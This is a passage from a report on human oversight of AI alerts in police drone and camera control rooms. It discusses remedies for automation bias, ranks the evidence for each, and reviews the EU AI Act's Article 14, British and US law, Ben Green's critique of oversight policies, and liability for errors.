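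The reviewers are unlikely to be fully independent even if they never speak to each other, because they look at the same video. Suppose five of the ten remaining false alerts look real to everybody, like the one for the man asleep on a bench. The second reviewer passes all five, along with 10% of the others, and precision reaches only 60%. More reviewers would hardly help with those five, though a different camera angle might.

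People may also check less carefully when they know a colleague is checking too. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, so adding a person does not automatically remove it. The calculation supports independent checking more than it supports second reviewers in general. The value of the EU AI Act's two-person rule for certain biometric matches would also depend on whether the two people check independently.

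The dashboard should hide the first reviewer's decision from the second so that they judge each alert independently. It could also mix in some alerts that the first reviewer rejected, so that the second can't assume a colleague has accepted everything in the queue. Reviewing ten rejected alerts would take another five minutes and might occasionally recover a real event. The department must also require both people to agree before officers act, since the London trials showed the risk of letting either one trigger a stop alone.

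This arrangement is better suited to alerts about a possible trespasser than to alerts about a possible shooting. For urgent alerts, the drone could take off while the second reviewer is still checking the alert.

### Limits on drones, alerts and screen time

The other remedies depend on operators having enough time to check alerts. In studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite, performance worsened when people were busy more than 70% of the time. Suppose a department adopts that limit and its operators spend half of each hour flying and talking to officers. That leaves 12 minutes an hour for alerts, enough for 24 checks of 30 seconds. If operators also spend ten seconds recording a first judgement each time, they have time for only 18 checks.

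The network of 300 cameras described earlier would produce over 100 false alerts an hour even with the strict threshold. If each operator checks 24 alerts an hour, checking them all would take five operators. A department with one operator would have to connect fewer cameras, watch for fewer types of event or raise the thresholds further. Otherwise the operator will end up ignoring some alerts, and nobody will know which ones.

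The equivalent for drones is to let each pilot fly fewer at once when the scenes need close attention. A department could keep to the FAA's typical limit of about four per pilot when the drones are flying home, but allow only one when a pilot's drone is following a man who may be armed.

In airport security, the EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. According to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how performance changes over that period, and many airports would find longer sessions more practical. The rule is therefore good evidence that a regulator can enforce a time limit, though not that 20 minutes is the right one. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners rotated between four checkpoint jobs. Control rooms could similarly rotate staff between flying,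 reviewing alerts and talking to officers, although handovers during a live incident carry risk.

### Oversight as a job

Recent research pays more attention to what it is like to check software all day. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as learning where the AI was weak and checking those areas, or concentrating on borderline cases.

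The participants then designed their own screens. They wanted to know what they were responsible for, understand what the AI could do, contribute something worthwhile, and compare notes with colleagues. Faas and colleagues combined these requests with research on job satisfaction to produce twelve design considerations. These are sensible suggestions, but the researchers did not test whether the resulting screens help people catch more errors.

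For police, the most useful suggestion may be to tell operators which errors to expect. A weekly list of the alerts that proved wrong, with the clips, would show them, for example, that the software flags umbrellas as rifles or fails on wet roads. It would also give them feedback that live control rooms usually lack.

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that supervising automation erodes the skills that supervision requires. This extends what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983. They recommend regular practice without the software, breaks, rotation between tasks, and having outputs approved only by people who don't benefit from the approval. They also want employers to drop targets that reward speed. A control room that praised operators for the number of drones launched or arrests assisted would encourage them to accept doubtful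 alerts. Practice without alerts seems especially worthwhile for operators who choose among many cameras, since they may lose their local knowledge of where to look if software always chooses for them.

Most of the research behind these arguments is about other kinds of work, such as writing and programming with AI. How quickly drone operators lose skills is unknown.

### Passing doubt on to officers

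An operator's good judgement doesn't help if it never reaches the officers, as happened in Baltimore County. The simplest remedy is to include the operator's doubts in the alert.

A good message to officers would separate what the software reported from what the operator can see. For example, an operator might say, "The software has reported a gun. The man has something small and dark in his right hand, but the picture is too poor to identify it. No caller has mentioned a weapon." This takes perhaps ten seconds to say, and officers would know from it that only the software has reported a gun.

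A cancellation should go to everyone who received the alert, and each of them should have to acknowledge it. The dashboard could keep the incident open until they do, so that a missing reply is noticeable. In Baltimore County, the principal would also have needed to receive and acknowledge the cancellation.

The students who used graded alarms acted on information about likelihood when it was simple and accurate. This is mildly encouraging, but they risked only a few cents by ignoring a yellow light. Officers approaching a man who may be armed have good reason to prepare for the worst, and might do so whether or not the operator sounds sure. It would also be dangerous if they relaxed after hearing "probably a phone" and the object turned out to be a gun.

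The officers who questioned Shaun Thompson already doubted the match, so doubt alone may not be enough. As well as what is likely, the message may need to include what to do, such as watching from a distance until the drone gets a clearer view.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

The ranking below puts controlled experiments first and gives more weight to large studies, repeated findings and research on professionals doing their real jobs. The first few places are close.

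| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Graded alerts or a stricter threshold, with a way to check | Several controlled experiments | Students, and real events far more common than on the street |
| 2 | Planted test events | Four years of data from 728 airport screeners | Proven as a measure, not as a cure, and no clear benefit on CCTV |
| 3 | Judging before seeing the answer | Experiment with 199 people | No gain in overall accuracy |
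| 4 | Training with failures | Small experiments with clear effects | Benefit tested only shortly after training |
| 5 | Limits on drones and alerts | Many studies showing that overload does harm | Little evidence for any particular limit |
| 6 | Explanations | Several experiments | Results point in opposite directions |
| 7 | A second reviewer | Calculation, and mixed experience in practice | Depends on independence, which is hard to achieve |
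| 8 | Redesigning the oversight job | Workshops and research on other work | No test of whether people catch more errors |
| 9 | Passing doubt to officers | Real cases in which its absence did harm | No experiment to show how officers would respond |

The designs are ranked by the strength of their evidence, so a low-ranked one may still work well. Passing on doubts about an alert ranks last, but it costs almost nothing and addresses the failure that did the most damage in Baltimore County, so a department could sensibly start there.

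None of the experiments behind this ranking appears to have tested police officers or police drone operators. The closest group is the airport screeners, who are also professionals whose mistakes matter. Police have used human review, most visibly in the London face recognition trials, where operators went from accepting every match to rejecting nearly half. But those trials had no comparison group, and the operators gained experience, got feedback and changed locations at the same time, so nobody can say which of these caused the change.

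## Laws that require a human decision

No police department currently has to adopt any of these designs, but the European Union's AI Act will require the makers of some systems to build them so that a person can oversee them effectively. Britain and the United States have no close equivalent, and their courts mostly apply older rules about when police may stop or arrest somebody. In all these places, police can usually act on an alert if a person makes the decision, so the public's protection depends heavily on how likely that person is to spot a mistake.

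### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act's rule on human oversight, Article 14, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias
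- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it with a stop button or something similar.

A dashboard can easily let an operator dismiss an alert or recall a drone, but enabling operators to understand the system's limits is much harder. They would need to know roughly what share of alerts from their own cameras is correct, and a provider that has tested its software only in other cities can't tell them. The article also softens the whole list with the words "as appropriate and proportionate".

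Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the EU AI Act names. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) says the Act may be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. But the Act requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, and awareness is a weak remedy. The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed nearly two thirds of its wrong recommendations.

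Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet this duty by just putting a notice in the manual. They argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely. This reading is more sensible, though courts have had little chance to consider it because the duty does not apply yet.

Providers also control only some of the causes of automation bias. A provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the police decide how many drones each pilot flies and how long a shift lasts. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier interpret the Act as making deployers share the duty wherever they control the causes,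 but this is not explicit in the text.

The focus on automation bias could also encourage the opposite mistake, because a provider worried about accusations of this bias might design a dashboard that encourages operators to reject correct alerts.

Enforcement would also be difficult. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties, although each member state decides whether to fine its own public bodies. A regulator could rarely prove automation bias from a single decision, because an operator who accepted a false gun alert may have misread a blurred picture. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the provider told overseers and how quickly those overseers made decisions. A log of forty approvals at two seconds each would be decent evidence of a problem.

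### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means using features such as faces to recognise people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification is important because a second reviewer who copies the first provides almost no additional check.

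The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police therefore have no automatic exemption, but a government can grant them one, even though their mistakes are among the most likely to lead to an arrest. An exemption is harder to justify for a drone than for a fixed camera, because a drone can often keep the person in view while a second reviewer checks.

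Even with an exemption, police would still have to follow Article 5, which prohibits them from using live face recognition in public places except for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. It also bars any decision based solely on a live match if the decision has an adverse legal effect on someone.

### Which alerts the Act covers

Most alerts on a police drone dashboard would probably fall outside Article 14. The Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III. The copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, includes systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch police or set priorities for dispatching them. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* and *Essential Services* give examples of what the list does and doesn't cover.

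| Software | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks emergency calls or recommends a police response | Yes | It affects who gets help first |
| Recognises faces from a distance | Yes | It identifies people biometrically |
| Singles out possible suspects from witness descriptions | Yes | It profiles individuals |
| Detects weapons, raised arms or a fighting stance | No | It does not identify or profile anyone |
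| Detects gunshots | No | It analyses sounds |
| Reads number plates | No | It identifies vehicles |

The Commission considers a drone that assesses a reported crime scene and detects armed people. It concludes that these functions alone do not make the system high-risk, although biometric functions could.

Strangely, Article 14 would not cover software like the detector that flagged a crisp packet as a gun in Baltimore County, although its alerts can bring armed officers to a teenager. The Commission's distinction between detecting an object and assessing a person is clear in principle, but it matters much less when someone is holding the object.

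Automatic launches are harder to classify. The Commission treats a wildfire system as high-risk if it triggers the dispatch of emergency services or clearly recommends where to send staff. By analogy, a dashboard that launches a drone for every gunshot alert might be high-risk even though the gunshot detector is not. It is unclear whether an uncrewed drone counts as an emergency service.

The Commission exempts a tool that collects data from drones and shows rescuers where casualties are, because it presents facts without ranking them. A dashboard that only displays alerts looks similar, but one that sorts them by urgency is closer to the software that ranks emergency calls. A fairly small design change could therefore make Article 14 apply.

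Axon's rules for finding people by their clothing are another borderline case. They could help single out a suspect from a witness's description, but matching a white top and blue trousers involves much less inference about a person than the Commission's example. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026, and such guidelines do not bind courts, so any of these classifications could change.

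### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers and deployers of systems already in use by public authorities by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly before that deadline. A police force that installed a high-risk dashboard in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied. A vendor that often updates its software might lose this extra time sooner.

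One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the high-risk standards, on quality management (European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025)). Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and the delay leaves time to include it.

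The Omnibus did not change Article 14, but it reworded a training duty that also covers systems outside the high-risk category. Providers and deployers must now support the development of their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For an operator who handles gun and gunshot alerts, this duty may be the only part of the Act that concerns their skills.

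### Britain

British law addresses the problem partly through data protection. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". If police make such a decision and it seriously affects someone, that person is generally entitled to safeguards, such as a chance to contest it. An operator who approves every match by reflex may not be meaningfully involved, but the Act sets no minimum review time or share of errors that the reviewer must catch.

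In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal also held that having an officer review each face match before anyone acted on it did not satisfy the force's duty to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. A lower court had given weight to that review. The appeal judges pointed out that people make mistakes too, especially when they identify strangers, and the experiments on face matching strongly support this.

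### State and city rules in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 14, but some states and cities limit how police can use face recognition results. A 2020 Washington state law bars police from using a result as the sole basis for probable cause, the standard for an arrest. Maryland adopted a similar limit in 2024 and requires additional, independently obtained evidence.

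After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the city agreed in a 2024 settlement not to arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition match, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up. The rule covers line-ups because they can falsely confirm a match. Face recognition tends to find people who resemble the suspect, so a witness may pick the same person only because of that resemblance.

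Of these laws, Virginia's 2025 law on license plate readers is the closest to a rule for the control room. Under it, an alert alone does not justify a stop. The officer must also have independent grounds for suspicion or confirm that the plate or the vehicle matches the record. This check could have prevented the stop in Sherwood, where the camera had misread a letter, but it would not have helped the woman in Wisconsin, whose plate matched an alert that police should have deleted.

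Rules against acting on an alert "alone" are easy to satisfy. An officer could add only that the person was near the scene and walked away quickly, which is true of many innocent people. Maryland's requirement of independent evidence is better, because a dispatcher who repeats the alert doesn't count as a second source.

Drone-specific rules mostly concern privacy. According to *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?* (Karp, 2026), Minnesota requires a warrant for face recognition on a police drone, and police there must delete drone video within seven days unless it belongs to an active investigation. Karp also describes lawsuits over access to drone video in Chula Vista and over drones filming private yards in Sonoma County, California. In 2024, the Michigan Supreme Court let a township use drone photographs in a civil case but declined to rule on whether taking them without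 a warrant was constitutional.

Deleting video quickly protects people who did nothing wrong, but it also makes overreliance harder to study. Video of a dismissed alert will seldom belong to an active investigation, so an auditor in Minnesota would have about a week to check whether the operator was right to dismiss it. A department could keep a small, tightly restricted sample for this purpose if the law allowed it.

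The police department in Berkeley, California, has proposed a drone policy that is detailed but does not deal with alerts. It permits 13 emergency uses and requires the watch commander, the police chief and the city manager to approve each one, which seems impractical for a drone that should arrive within minutes. It also requires the department to delete footage within 60 days unless it is evidence. In February 2026, UC Berkeley's Criminal Law & Justice Center advised the city to reject the programme, partly because the policy had no measures of success. The center's list of critical gaps includes audio recording, vendors' access to data and unequal use across neighbourhoods, but not how operators should verify an alert.

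### When an alert justifies a stop

American police can briefly stop someone only if they have reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to a crime. Courts have not set a percentage for how likely the crime must be. An alert from the lenient detector in the earlier example would be wrong about eleven times in twelve, so the alert alone would be poor grounds for a stop. A plate match that an officer has checked against a current record is far stronger grounds.

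Courts have faced a similar problem with anonymous tips. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), a caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. Officers found him there and searched him. The US Supreme Court held the search unlawful because accurately describing the man did not show that the caller knew about a gun. A drone operator who finds a man at the spot marked by a gun alert has similarly confirmed only that he is there.

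Lower courts have applied similar reasoning to automated alerts. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the stop of a car near the site of a ShotSpotter alert. The court compared the alert to an anonymous tip, but police also had 911 calls, and the car was the only one on the street. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), officers held a woman at gunpoint after a plate reader misread one digit of her license plate. Both sides accepted that an unconfirmed alert was not enough to justify a stop. The court left a jury to decide whether the sergeant could reasonably assume his colleagues had checked the plate.

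British and American law differ on whether an officer can rely on a colleague's suspicion. In the United States, an officer can generally act on a colleague's message if the colleague had reasonable suspicion, even if the message doesn't explain why. In Britain, the House of Lords held in *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1997) that the arresting officer must personally have grounds for suspicion, which can come from a briefing but not from an order alone. A British drone operator therefore has a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to tell officers what the video shows. If an American operator says only "stop him", officers may make the stop without anyone having had reasonable suspicion.

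Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, argues that AI is starting to create the suspicion itself. He describes a US Border Patrol programme that analyses plate-reader data and flags drivers for stops because their journeys look unusual. An operator who gets a gun alert can check the video to see whether a man is holding a gun, but has nothing to check that would show whether a long drive is suspicious. In another example, an immigration officer who testified about a raid based on a software lead did not know what evidence had produced the software's recommendations.

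Laperruque's most worrying example is Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app used by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to Congressman Bennie Thompson, ICE officials told lawmakers that a match was "definitive" and that an officer could ignore a birth certificate showing US citizenship. If this account is right, the agency has made the strong form of automation bias its policy, and better training or a better screen would do little to help.

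A drone can supply specific facts that an alert lacks, such as that a man is pointing a rifle at a shop. It can also supply weak evidence, such as someone hurrying indoors, which is a sensible response to gunfire.

### Ben Green's objection

All these rules assume that a person can catch the software's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that depend on human oversight and argued that the assumption is mostly wrong. People follow bad advice, reject good advice and have trouble telling the two apart. He also argued that the policies cause harm. They legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any concern about errors by promising human review. They also let the agency and the vendor escape blame when that review fails.

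Ben Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review. He does not conclude that software should decide alone.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small standardised difference of 0.23. It still did much better than people alone, by 0.64.

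When people were more accurate than the AI, combining the two beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Software now seems to be better than people at matching strangers' faces, since Hua's participants were less accurate with the software's help than the software was alone. People may be better at telling a fight from horseplay, because it depends on context that they understand well. If so, a human check would be most useful for the alerts that Article 14 leaves out.

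The meta-analysis supports Ben Green only in part, because it sets a higher standard than the law does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding goals for human oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and performing better with the AI than either the human or the AI could alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' main comparison tests the third. Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise harm, which an overseer could do by catching the few errors that matter most, even if average accuracy fell somewhat.

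Requiring a human decision does not ensure that errors are caught, because experiments on automation bias show that people often miss them. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight fails easily, that it can introduce new errors and that researchers do not yet understand what makes it succeed. They say someone must be given the task of oversight, with enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. They also want several layers of oversight, so that one person reviews individual outputs while others look for patterns over weeks and check compliance with the law.

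London's experience with face recognition supports the idea of layers. Raising the threshold probably did more good than reviewing matches one at a time, and that decision was one for someone looking at the whole system. But the framework is a proposal, so police would still have to show that it reduced harm in their own control rooms.

Another reply to Ben Green is that removing the person would be worse. This is often true. Safety staff in Baltimore County correctly cancelled the alert about the crisp packet, and operators in London rejected 16 matches that might otherwise have led to stops. Even a mediocre check prevents some harm if everything else stays the same.

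Requiring a human check may change other things too, which is Ben Green's point about legitimising bad systems. In the earlier example, the lenient detector with a reviewer who defers to it leaves about 50 false alerts a shift. The strict detector with no reviewer leaves about 10, although it also misses one or two more real events. A department that chose the lenient detector because "a human will check" could easily stop more innocent people than one with a stricter detector and no check.

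Ben Green is probably too pessimistic about how well people can oversee algorithms in good conditions, but he is right that agencies relying on human oversight should have to prove it works. A police department could test its operators with planted alerts before relying on them as a safeguard. None of the rules described here sets a minimum share of false alerts that operators must catch.

### Who answers for an error

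Face recognition software picked out Angela Lipps as a suspect in a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and police arrested her at her home in Tennessee in July 2025. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but she spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) reports that the software's maker described it as one tool in a wider investigation and said trained police must corroborate its results independently. West Fargo police admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on AI tools used by a "partner agency".

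The maker's position is reasonable in the Lipps case, because any competent investigator should have checked where Lipps was, and no improvement to the software would excuse the failure to do so. The argument is weaker for a drone operator who has 30 seconds, a blurred picture and three other incidents open. A vendor that advertises one-click launches and fewer staff cannot fairly assume that operators will investigate carefully before each click.

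The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The person takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

Existing law makes it easier to sue the police than the vendor. In England and Wales, a chief constable is liable for officers' unlawful acts, so someone the police wrongly detain can claim against the force without first showing which operator was at fault. In the United States, officers often have immunity unless they broke clearly established law, and a city is liable under federal civil rights law only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. A victim could lose against both the officer and the city if the officer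 reasonably trusted an alert and the city had a sound policy that nobody followed.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It could make a vendor pay if a defective alert system led to an injury. But it covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone handcuffed for an hour but not otherwise harmed would probably have to claim against the police.

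A fairer approach would make each party answer for what it controls. Suppose an operator relays a software alert that mistakes a phone for a gun. If the software marked such alerts "95% confident" when only half were right, the vendor should bear much of the blame. If the department had given the operator four live scenes to watch, its managers should bear much of it. If the operator had a clear view, plenty of time and a reliable system, but didn't check the video, the responsibility is mostly the operator's.

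Departments can settle some of this in the purchase contract. They could require the vendor to disclose how often each type of alert is correct on video like the department's own, to report changes to the model, and to compensate the department if performance falls below an agreed level. They would also need a log of what the operator saw and when. Without one, an investigator may have only the record of the operator's click, which makes the operator look responsible whatever the cause.
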